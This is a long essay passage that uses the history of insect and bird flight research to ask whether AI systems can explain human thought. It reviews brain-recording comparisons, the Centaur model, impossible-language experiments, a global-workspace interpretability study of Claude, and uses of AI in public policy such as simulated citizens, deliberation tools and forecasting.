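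The theory fits birds well but not perfectly. In Scientific American's *Fly Like a Fly*, the biologist Michael Dickinson says it works "fairly well" to treat a bird's wing as an aeroplane's at each moment and add up the lift over the whole stroke. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* describes how Geoffrey Spedding tested conventional theory by using bubbles to trace the eddies that birds leave behind them. In the wake of a slow-flying pigeon, he and his colleagues found only about half the downward momentum needed to support the bird. He didn't find enough until 2003, when he and two other colleagues used finer methods on the wake of a small songbird. Birds also use at least one effect that ordinary airliner wings don't rely on. *Bridging Biology and Engineering* reports that swirls of air can form along the front edges of their wings and add lift, even in a glide.

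### Why aircraft theory failed for insects

Insect flight was much harder to explain. After the first aeroplanes, scientists applied the same theory to insects and could not account for the forces their wings produce. Sane's *Steady or Unsteady?* describes how the Danish zoologist Torkel Weis-Fogh looked for where the theory failed. He filmed hovering insects and calculated the smallest lift coefficient that would keep each one up. He then compared it with the largest that a wing of that size could produce in steady flow, where the force at each instant doesn't depend on how the wing moved before. In 1973 he concluded that steady flow could explain how most insects hover, but not a few, such as the tiny wasp *Encarsia formosa*.

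The wasp claps its wings together above its back and flings them apart. Normally, a wing that starts to move sheds a whirl of air, or vortex, from its rear edge, which delays the lift. When two wings fling apart, their starting vortices cancel out, so the lift comes at once. The mathematician James Lighthill worked out the theory in the same year that his report on AI was published. He worked closely with a biologist on one animal, which is what he had recommended for people who make computer models of the brain.

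In 1984 Charles Ellington, a zoologist at Cambridge, reviewed the data and concluded that Weis-Fogh had been too optimistic about steady flow. He and his colleagues later used smoke to make the air visible around the wings of the hawkmoth *Manduca sexta*, and published their findings in 1996. For a closer look they built the "flapper", a scaled-up robot that copied the wing movements of a hovering moth. In *The vortex wake of a "hovering" model hawkmoth*, van den Berg and Ellington (1997) released smoke from the front edge of the robot's wing and saw a small but strong vortex along that edge during the downstroke, which stayed attached for about three quarters of the wing's length.

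The low air pressure inside such a vortex pulls the wing upwards. An aeroplane's wing at the same steep angle would also form a vortex, but the vortex would soon break away and the wing would stall. On the moth, air flows along the vortex towards the wing tip, which Ellington's group thought kept the vortex stable. The group calculated that this produced enough lift for the moth to carry an extra load of half its own weight, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'RoboMoth' Helps Solve the Great Insect-Flight Caper*. Engineers already knew of a similar vortex on aircraft with triangular wings, so aircraft research did help once someone knew which part to use.

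Dickinson wanted to measure the forces on a fruit fly's wing throughout its stroke. No sensor was small enough to fit on the wing, and he writes in *Come Fly with Me* that computers could not yet calculate the forces accurately. Air also feels thick and sticky at that scale (Zimmer 2002). Dickinson therefore built Robofly, a pair of plastic wings 25 cm long that six motors moved through a fly's wingbeat in a tank of mineral oil.

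The oil kept the model's Reynolds number equal to the insect's. This number is the fluid's density times the wing's speed and size, divided by the fluid's viscosity, and it compares the effects of inertia and viscosity. Caltech's *Dynamically-Scaled Robotic Insects (Robofly)* explains that if this number and a second one for the rhythm of the flapping match the insect's, the flow around the model matches too. In air, a wing a hundred times as long as a fly's would have to beat ten thousand times more slowly, and the force on it would be no larger than on the fly's. In oil of the right viscosity, a stroke takes six or seven seconds and the force is tens of thousands of times larger, so ordinary sensors can track it.

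Dickinson, Fritz-Olaf Lehmann and Sanjay Sane reported the results in *Wing Rotation and the Aerodynamic Basis of Insect Flight* (1999), identifying three sources of lift. Delayed stall, which Ellington had found, produces lift as the wing sweeps through the air. Rotational circulation comes from the wing's quick turn at the end of each stroke, which acts like backspin on a tennis ball. Wake capture follows, when the wing meets the air it has just set moving and recovers some of the energy. The last two increased lift by up to 35%, according to *Aerodynamic Evaluation of Flapping Wings with Leading-Edge Twisting*.

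The lift equation still held, but the coefficients researchers had measured on fixed wings were too low. Once they measured them on flapping wings, Sane writes, it was again reasonable to expect a steady-flow model to predict the forces. Researchers are still revising the details. *Centripetal Acceleration Reaction*, a simulation of insect flight, reproduces the hawkmoth's vortex and proposes a further source of lift.

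Researchers learned how insects fly from two machines that copied insects but could not fly themselves. Airliners improved every decade without helping anyone understand how a fly stays in the air. If thinking is similar, we could learn less about people from an AI system that outperforms them than from a clumsy model built to behave as they do.

### Whether AI should imitate people

AI researchers usually take a different lesson from flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that artificial flight succeeded when the Wrights and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford made the case at length in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), which criticizes Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. The equivalent test for flight would be whether a machine can pass for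 a bird, and they doubt that any aircraft ever will, since none can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They think copying feathers and flapping made sense while nobody knew which parts mattered. Progress came when the Wrights split the task into separate problems, such as lift and sideways balance, and solved each by whatever means worked.

Hayes and Ford also argue that even someone who mainly wants to understand human intelligence should not try to build a replica of a human. Their example is the airfoil, the curved section of a wing. They write that a bird's wing is too complicated to suggest the idea, but that after experiments with artificial flyers anyone could recognize a gull's wing as an airfoil. This matches Orville's comparison with a magician, but it doesn't fit Lilienthal, who measured curved plates because birds' wings are curved. The Wrights stopped copying how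 birds flap but used the curve of their wings, and perhaps the twist.

Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, adds in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) that people got the idea of flying without flapping from eagles soaring on warm air. He also describes a cartoon in which a researcher who ignores birds writes down a measure of flight, optimizes it, and ends up with a catapult. A catapult does send things through the air, sometimes better than a wing would. His real-world example is a DeepMind program that played the video game *Breakout* at a "human level". His team found that small changes, even to the screen's brightness, badly hurt the program's play, while people barely notice them.

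Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, quote Russell and Norvig's sentence and accept that AI doesn't have to be modeled on people. They still expect engineers to benefit from studying how people solve problems, as long as people remain the best example of intelligence. They say that people learn by building models of cause and effect, using an understanding of objects and other minds that infants already have, while the neural networks of the time mostly recognized patterns. Their list of tasks at which people beat machines, which included understanding speech and language, is now largely out of date. That weakens their advice to engineers, but not their reason for comparing how people and machines learn.

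### Does thinking have a shared constraint?

A gull and an airliner both have to push enough air downwards to hold up their weight, and the lift equation describes how. An eye and a camera both have to focus the light from each point of a scene. A catapult's stone obeys the same laws of motion as a gull but stays up by a different effect, so studying the stone does not show how wings work. Optics helped explain the eye, and aerodynamics helped explain bird flight, because the machine and the animal solved the same physical problem in the same way and because people could check the theory's predictions on the animal.

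Ford (2019) suggests that thinking has something similar, writing, "Perhaps computation itself is the air that provides lift for the wings of thought." On this view, the laws of reasoning apply to any thinker, just as aerodynamics applies to metal and feathers. But the general theory of computation rules out too little. A universal computer can run any program, which is why Turing expected one to be able to imitate a brain, and also why the theory doesn't show which program a brain runs. The combinatorial explosion does limit every thinker, since a few more steps can produce more paths than any brain or computer could check, but Deep Blue and Kasparov dealt with that limit differently.

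The mathematics of evidence helps explain some simple judgements. Suppose a person both sees and feels the height of a small ridge, and each sense makes random errors. The most accurate estimate weights each sense by one divided by the variance of its errors. If sight has a quarter of the variance of touch, it should get 80% of the weight. This applies to robots as much as to people. In 2002 the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested people on this task. As the visual signal was made noisier, people relied less on sight and more on touch, much as the formula predicts. This formula is probably the nearest thing in psychology to the lift equation, but it covers only a small part of perception, and nobody has a similar equation for planning a holiday or following an argument.

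McCarthy's remarks about aircraft suggested that the more demands a machine has to meet, the fewer designs will work. Flight partly supports this idea. When the engineer Ron Fearing, working with Dickinson, set out to build a robot the size of a housefly, he gave it flapping wings that also rotate, and by 2003 it could produce about 70% of the force it needed to fly. Yet small drones hover on spinning rotors, which no animal has, so at least two very different designs work for small machines that hover. AGI would have to meet far more demands than a small drone, which may narrow the choice, but the history of flight gives no reason to expect that only the human design would work.

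## What AI systems have shown about human thought so far

Researchers can now check how closely one existing design for a thinking machine, the language model, resembles people. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When Newell and Simon compared a program with a student, only people could do many of the things these models do now. Researchers have tested the models against brain recordings, people's choices in psychology experiments and the limits on which languages people can learn.

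### Brain recordings

In a typical study, people read or hear sentences in a scanner that measures blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers run the same sentences through a language model and record the activity of its artificial neurons, which gives a list of numbers x for each sentence. For each block of tissue they then look for a list of weights w that brings the weighted sum w·x close to the measured response y, by minimizing

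Σ(y − w·x)² + λ|w|²

The second term penalizes large weights, because a model with thousands of numbers could otherwise fit the noise. The researchers use the weights to predict responses to sentences they left out of the fitting, and correlate these predictions with the recordings. Since the recordings are noisy, they usually divide the correlation by an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach. If that estimate is 0.3, a model with a correlation of 0.3 scores 100%, although it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the raw signal.

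Martin Schrimpf and colleagues applied this method to 43 language models in 2021. *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 explained almost all the variation in brain activity that a model could explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, while skill at other language tests made no such difference. Schrimpf's group took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain handles language. Oddly, some untrained models with random weights also predicted brain activity reliably.

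The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that a network can predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's mechanism. Their main examples come from vision. In ordinary photographs an object's shape and texture go together, so a network that recognizes cats by their fur can predict activity in a brain that recognizes them by their outline. The difference appears only when an experimenter separates the two, for example by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. People identify that image as a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant.

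Language recordings have similar problems. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined the data that Schrimpf's group had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so when researchers pick test sentences at random from a passage, the activity for each one resembles the activity for nearby sentences used for fitting. With test sentences chosen this way, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When the researchers instead kept whole stretches of text for testing, sentence length and position accounted for everything the untrained models had predicted. Those two features and the meanings of single words accounted for most of the trained models' success.

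The claim about prediction has also weakened. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) used recordings from 51 people and found that a model's accuracy at predicting the next word was a poor guide to how well it fits brain data. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* found that, within a single model, the layers that best predict words are not the ones that best predict brain activity. It proposes that language models fit brain data because they learn a wide range of features of language, which any system that understands language would need.

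Two later results are harder to dismiss. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a GPT-based model to choose new sentences that should strongly excite or quiet the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in new participants. With the model's help, the group also found that the response depended on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. In 2025, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients as they listened to a podcast, and found that in language areas, deeper layers of a language model matched activity that came later after each word. This resemblance is more specific than a high overall score, but it doesn't show that the brain and the model do the same thing at each stage.

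In the strictest recent test, none of the 146 final comparisons between language models and brain recordings passed. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used three sets of recordings and required more than prediction. A model's features had to beat controls, such as the same features shifted in time, and reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another. They also had to lose accuracy in the right places when Jia removed a particular mechanism, and come close to the agreement between brains. In the first stage, 196 of 414 comparisons beat a simple baseline, so a looser study could have reported many successes.

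Jia checked whether the test could succeed by treating one brain recording as the "model" of another. This worked for repeated recordings in one data set but failed between different people listening to a podcast. Since even another human brain fails on the podcast recordings, a language model's failure on them means little. Jia doesn't claim that language models can never match brains, and the work is a single-author preprint, but it shows how much of the apparent resemblance depends on the choice of controls.

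### Centaur and people's choices

Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of experiment. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover many kinds with one model. They converted 160 experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 participants. They then tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The tuned model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the tuning better than the specialized models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when the team changed the story around a task, such as by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

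In one well-known task, a person picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other's, and the second stage may give a reward. If a reward follows the less common route, someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will pick the same first option again, while someone who understands the layout will switch, because the other option leads to that second stage more often. People differ in how much they use each strategy.

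According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur reproduced this spread of strategies, including the poorer ones, when it played the task by itself. When it predicted people's choices, its average error was 0.51, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option each person chose. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% (e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60), compared with 50% for a coin flip. But Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where a first choice is likely to lead, so researchers could not learn from it how people plan in this task, even if its predictions were perfect.

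Critics have since tested Centaur on altered tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task description with an instruction always to choose one particular option. A system that understood the text would have obeyed, but Centaur often still favoured the answers people had given in the original experiment. One likely reason is that it had learned patterns in the data that do not depend on what the task is about, such as how people's earlier choices predict their later ones. Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Centaur therefore clearly fails Stuart Sutherland's standard that a model of people must share their limits.

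Binz and colleagues also give an example of how Centaur could help explain human choices. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of unequal reliability. Another language model proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong. When the team examined those choices, they found that people had followed the most reliable expert even when the other product had more good ratings. A short formula that combined both considerations then predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

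The formula explains something about those choices, and Centaur helped by showing that the first rule had missed a discoverable pattern. Centaur was useful here more as a measuring instrument than as a theory of the mind. A model that predicts people's answers without explaining them can also have practical uses, such as standing in for survey respondents.

### Languages people do not learn

In a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-writers claimed that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. Linguists call a language impossible if it has a kind of rule that no known human language has, such as making a sentence negative by putting "not" after the fourth word. The rules of human languages depend on phrases. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", because it belongs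 to the main clause, and children hardly ever move the first. If language models lack whatever leads children to such rules, they cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.

Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested Chomsky's prediction in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, in which they shuffled the words, reversed them, or moved a marker on the verb four places to the right. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Contrary to the prediction, the models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

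However, this comparison depends on how the altered languages differ from English. Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner would do worse on it. The linguist Tim Hunter found a subtler problem with the counting rule. The ordinary version kept the marker beside its verb, while the altered version moved it away, so the models may have struggled with the distance rather than the counting. A fair test would compare a rule that counts words with a rule that depends on phrases, with similar distances in both. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that Hunter's re-analysis doesn't settle what such a test would find.

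Later experiments conflict with this finding. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on a variety of languages and found that it tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but perplexity did not always separate the two. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same method on more languages and more alterations, with about 80 training runs. In most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. Even on an easier test that looked at all the learning curves together, they found no consistent gap between real and impossible languages.

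*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large gap in the other direction. After training, a GPT-2 model's average error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a language with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text (perplexities of about 2.3, 5.1 and 6.1). Reversed text contains as much information as the original, so an ideal learner would do equally well on both. A gap of this size must therefore come from the learner or from how the text was prepared, although chance may also have contributed, since the study trained each model only once.

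Chomsky's claim was too strong as stated, since GPT-2 does have trouble with some altered languages. But the evidence doesn't show that the same languages are hard for GPT-2 and for people, as a theory of human language learning would require. The evidence that people can't learn such languages is also weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers both real grammatical rules and made-up rules that no language uses. The volunteers learned the made-up rules, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language, rose with learning only for the real ones. Adults can evidently solve the made-up rules as puzzles, and it would be unethical to raise a child on them to test whether they can be learned as a first language.

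### Opening a system that nobody designed

All these studies compare a model with people mostly by looking for matching outputs or patterns. But since nobody wrote the steps that a trained network takes, its makers may understand it no better than they understand a brain. People who still hope to learn from such models reply that researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain.

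Full access to a system does not guarantee that researchers will understand it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from an early home computer. They could observe and disable every transistor, and they found some that, when disabled, stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting without affecting other games. But those transistors had no function specific to *Donkey Kong*, and the methods fell far short of explaining the chip, which engineers understand completely.

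*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is a better example of what access to a model's internals can do. In it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside the company's Claude models for something like conscious access in people. They drew on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, from which it reaches the other processes and can be used for speech and reasoning.

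A language model processes each token through a series of layers. The Anthropic team measured how a small change in activity at one layer would, on average, change the activity at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones:

J = average of ∂(activity at the last layer) / ∂(activity at this layer)

They averaged over a thousand texts to separate what the model is generally ready to output from what it happens to output in one context. Combining J with the model's output vocabulary gives a direction for each token. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some later point. The team used the name J-space for the patterns made by combining a few of these directions.

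The team gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They could read "spider" in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in two Claude models and 54% in a smaller one. In another test, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage. When questioned, Claude identified the language as "French" and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

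The difference between the last two results resembles the difference between deliberate and automatic thought in people. Removing the strongest J-space directions also brought accuracy on multi-step questions close to zero, but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. It harmed Claude's performance on arithmetic problems much less when Claude could write down its steps.

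So researchers identified some of the steps a system takes, though nobody had programmed it to take them, and confirmed them by intervening in the system. This is a good but partial answer to the claim that trained networks must remain opaque. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, some of the readings make no sense to anyone, and the team doesn't know how information gets into the J-space.

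Anthropic published the outside responses it invited as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps but takes no strong view on the comparison with a human workspace. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of Claude's representations have a privileged role but want more evidence that they form a single system. They note that the method selects directions with large effects on later output, so their wide influence is less surprising than it sounds.

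### What Claude's workspace says about people

No people took part in the Anthropic study, so it cannot by itself confirm a theory about human thought. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, make a stronger claim for the finding, which they call a landmark. Nobody built a workspace into Claude, but training produced something like one, which suggests to them that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of thinking flexibly. If so, the finding would help explain why people have one, a question that belongs to the first of David Marr's three levels, which covers what a system computes and why.

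But Claude learned from text written by people. If people have workspaces, their writing presumably reflects how they reason, and a model trained to predict that writing could acquire a similar organization. Finding a workspace in a network trained without human language would be much better evidence that workspaces are a general solution. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested several of the tests while the study was under way, so the agreement between theory and model does not come from blind predictions.

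They list differences too, as do the Anthropic researchers.

| | People, according to the theory's supporters | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount held at once | Usually 3 or 4 items in working memory | About 25 active token directions, which form roughly six separate ideas |
| Entry to the workspace | Sudden and all-or-none, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus | A sharp choice between two readings of an ambiguous word, about a third of the way through the layers |
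| What sustains a thought | Loops between brain areas | No loops within a single pass, though the model can write words and read them back |
| Access to the recent past | Fades within seconds | Earlier parts of the conversation remain available |
| Form of the contents | Words, images, planned movements | Mostly words, as far as this method can detect |

The finding does give neuroscientists something to look for in the human brain. The original brain theory predicted that particular cells, with long connections across the cortex, would carry conscious contents. In Claude, the same units carry workspace contents and everything else, in overlapping patterns. Dehaene and Naccache want to know whether the human prefrontal cortex also uses overlapping patterns, and recordings from large numbers of neurons could show this. They expect that the brain evolved dedicated cells because of its physical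 limits. If the recordings supported overlapping patterns, research on a language model would have led neuroscientists to a fact about people that their theory had not predicted.

So far, research on human thought has helped explain AI systems more than AI systems have helped explain human thought. For example, psychologists had already found that in people, learning to link two signals seems to require awareness when the signals are separated by a second or two, but not when they overlap. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey ran a similar test on Claude using words. Early results show that removing the J-space impairs Claude's ability to link words that are far apart, but not neighbouring words.

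### The argument that learning cannot produce a human-like mind

Iris van Rooij and colleagues think that hopes of understanding the mind by building one rest on a mistake. They use "makeism" for the belief that, because thinking is a form of computation, people can recreate it in a machine and will then understand it. In their 2024 paper, they try to prove that recreating thinking is infeasible when the machine has to learn from data.

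The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who may use any learning method, existing or not. She can draw error-free examples of situations together with the ways a person might behave in them. She has to produce a program of limited size that, in a new situation, chooses a human-like behaviour more often than chance, by more than a negligible margin. The proof shows that a fast method for her task would also quickly solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. If no fast method exists for a large class of hard problems, as nearly all experts assume, then no method can do her job in a realistic time as situations become more complex.

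Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error in one such proof to an assumption about the data. The proof needs the examples to come from an arbitrary distribution, which could be as disordered as the hard problem requires. Human behaviour has a particular structure, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard cases. Similarly, no program can shorten every possible file, but programs compress English text very well because it is full of patterns.

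He also names two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems, which make some structured patterns easy to learn even though arbitrary ones are not. Restricting the proof to a subset of human behaviour would raise the problem of defining that subset.

Guerzhoy's objection looks sound, so the proof is no longer a reason to think that AGI cannot come from learning, though the objection doesn't show that learning will succeed. The abilities of present systems don't directly refute the theorem either, because it concerns how the required computation grows as situations get more complex, and because van Rooij and colleagues regard current systems as decoys that only look human-like.

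They also claim that computational theory helps explain the mind whether or not anyone builds one, and this claim doesn't depend on the proof. Van Rooij had applied the same mathematics to theories of human thought for years before the paper. If a theory requires the brain to solve a problem that would take any computer longer than a lifetime, people cannot think that way, however well the theory fits a small experiment.

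## How AGI might improve public policy

AGI could improve public policy in three ways. Building it might produce a theory of how people learn, decide and make mistakes, which governments could use when they design schools, health services, laws and institutions. AGI systems might do some of the analysis, by testing policies on simulated people, drafting compromises or forecasting results. If companies release increasingly capable systems gradually, governments might learn what AI can do while mistakes still do little harm.

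### What a better theory of people would change

Pension saving is a good test of the first route, because governments have already changed policy to fit a theory of how people decide. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea showed that workers are much more likely to join an employer's pension scheme if they are enrolled automatically. At a large American company, 86% of automatically enrolled new employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. Most kept the contribution rate that the company had picked for them. In the standard economic model, a worker weighs present against future income and picks the saving rate that suits her, so automatic enrolment should make little difference when the form to join or leave takes only a few minutes. Britain began to require automatic enrolment in 2012.

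A simple model of procrastination can explain this. Suppose joining costs a worker £50 worth of trouble, and each day's delay costs her £2 in lost employer contributions. She counts anything that happens later at only a fraction β of its value. Joining today costs her 50, while joining tomorrow seems to cost β(50 + 2), so she puts it off whenever

β < 50/52 ≈ 0.96

Tomorrow she faces the same choice. Someone with a β of 1 joins on the first day, but someone with a β of 0.9 may never join, and loses about £730 a year. Estimates of β vary widely between experiments, and many are below 0.96.

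A β of 0.6 and a β of 0.9 both support enrolling people automatically, so a more precise model would not change that decision. Rival explanations, such as that people take the default as a recommendation or never notice the form, support it too. But the best default contribution depends on which explanation is right. A high default may suit most people if they merely procrastinate, but if they take it as advice, it could mislead a worker who ought to pay off a debt first. To settle this, a government would need a theory that predicts what a particular household would choose after careful thought and what it would give up to pay for that choice, and nobody has such a theory.

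Even a theory of individual decisions would not be enough to predict a policy's effects. In 2024 James Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic pension enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, partly because people change jobs and cash out their pensions. Economists learned this from employers' records, and such a theory would not have told them how often people change jobs.

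This route also depends on AGI first helping scientists understand the mind. So far, even Centaur, the model tuned on millions of human choices, predicts people's behavior better than it explains it. Institutions also don't always use the theory they have. Psychologists have known since the 1880s that people remember more when they spread their practice over time, yet many courses still encourage cramming.

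### Simulated citizens

Instead of relying on a theory, a government could also ask a machine that imitates people how they would respond to a policy. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built imitations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated the survey, games and experiments two weeks later. The team gave a language model what they had learned about each person and asked it to answer as that person would.

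*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains the 85% figure that became well known in 2024. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park's team has since repeated the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added useful comparisons. The last column divides each score by how accurately people matched their own answers.

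| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct | Relative to the person's own consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

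The interviews clearly help, but 85% is less impressive when giving everyone the same answer scores 75%.

The simulations are weaker at predicting what a change would do, which is mostly what policymakers want to know. Across the five experiments, they got the relative sizes of the effects roughly right, but even the best-informed simulations typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9. A tax office might use them to choose between five draft reminder letters, but not to decide whether any letter is worth the cost of sending. In the money games, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice, and they behaved too much like the rational earners in economics textbooks. That is a serious weakness for testing savings policies, because the textbook model of saving fails in much the same way.

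Later work has extended the method to other countries and to policy questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its method got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% to 82.9% for other methods. Researchers have also simulated a universal basic income among more than 10,000 artificial people, and simulated how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. Governments seem to prefer asking real citizens. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers cases from 22 countries and lists simulation among nine uses of AI, but the widespread uses are making sense of large numbers of comments, answering questions and translating.

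### Machines that draft compromises

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people privately write short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings as votes to choose the leading drafts. The members then rank those drafts and criticize the winner, and the machine revises it.

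In 75 of the groups, the team also trained one member as a mediator to write rival statements, and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

In the main experiments, agreement within groups rose by about eight points. The team measured agreement as the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. In a group of five, one person changing sides shifts the score by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points means roughly one net convert for every five groups that discussed a question. That is a modest change for fifteen minutes' work, but groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. When members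 preferred the human mediator's statement, they converged to a similar degree, which suggests that the procedure matters more than who or what drafts the statement.

The team repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a different objection from Volpe, that Habermas himself did not want people to steer debate towards consensus. A machine trained to win approval might play down a disagreement that people need to discuss.

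Another limit is that people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) explores handing this work to AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the representatives might reach an agreement without changing the citizens' own views.

Some governments already use AI in consultations, though mostly for simpler tasks than mediation. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California asked survivors what they needed. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, experts used generative AI to help turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, and residents then voted on them. People involved in the programme write in the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) that the resulting plan is shaping decisions on burying utility lines, fire-resistant building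 standards and permits. They have an interest in the programme's success, and officials might well have buried power lines after a fire anyway. California has since consulted its 247,000 state employees and, in 2026, the general public about AI's effects on the economy.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how more than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden answered a question about adult social care, and 41 of them then discussed it online. In Cambridge, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse a public consultation. But Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* examines how condensing 1,289 comments into 19 options also determines which concerns officials see.

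### Forecasts of what a policy would do

AI forecasting improved faster than expected. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said its professional forecasters still beat AI models and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, on its own set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

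The best forecasting systems are general language models with additions. Their makers have models from several companies investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer. Some buy paywalled data. They can also have a model forecast from only what people knew on some past date, then adjust its instructions until it would have done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of these companies, says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He still regards the forecasting tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests of AI against people.

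Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether something will happen, but a minister wants to know what will happen if she acts. About a year before the Cup, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like hers. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the institute believe the systems are still worse at them than the top superforecasters, but nobody has measured this recently.

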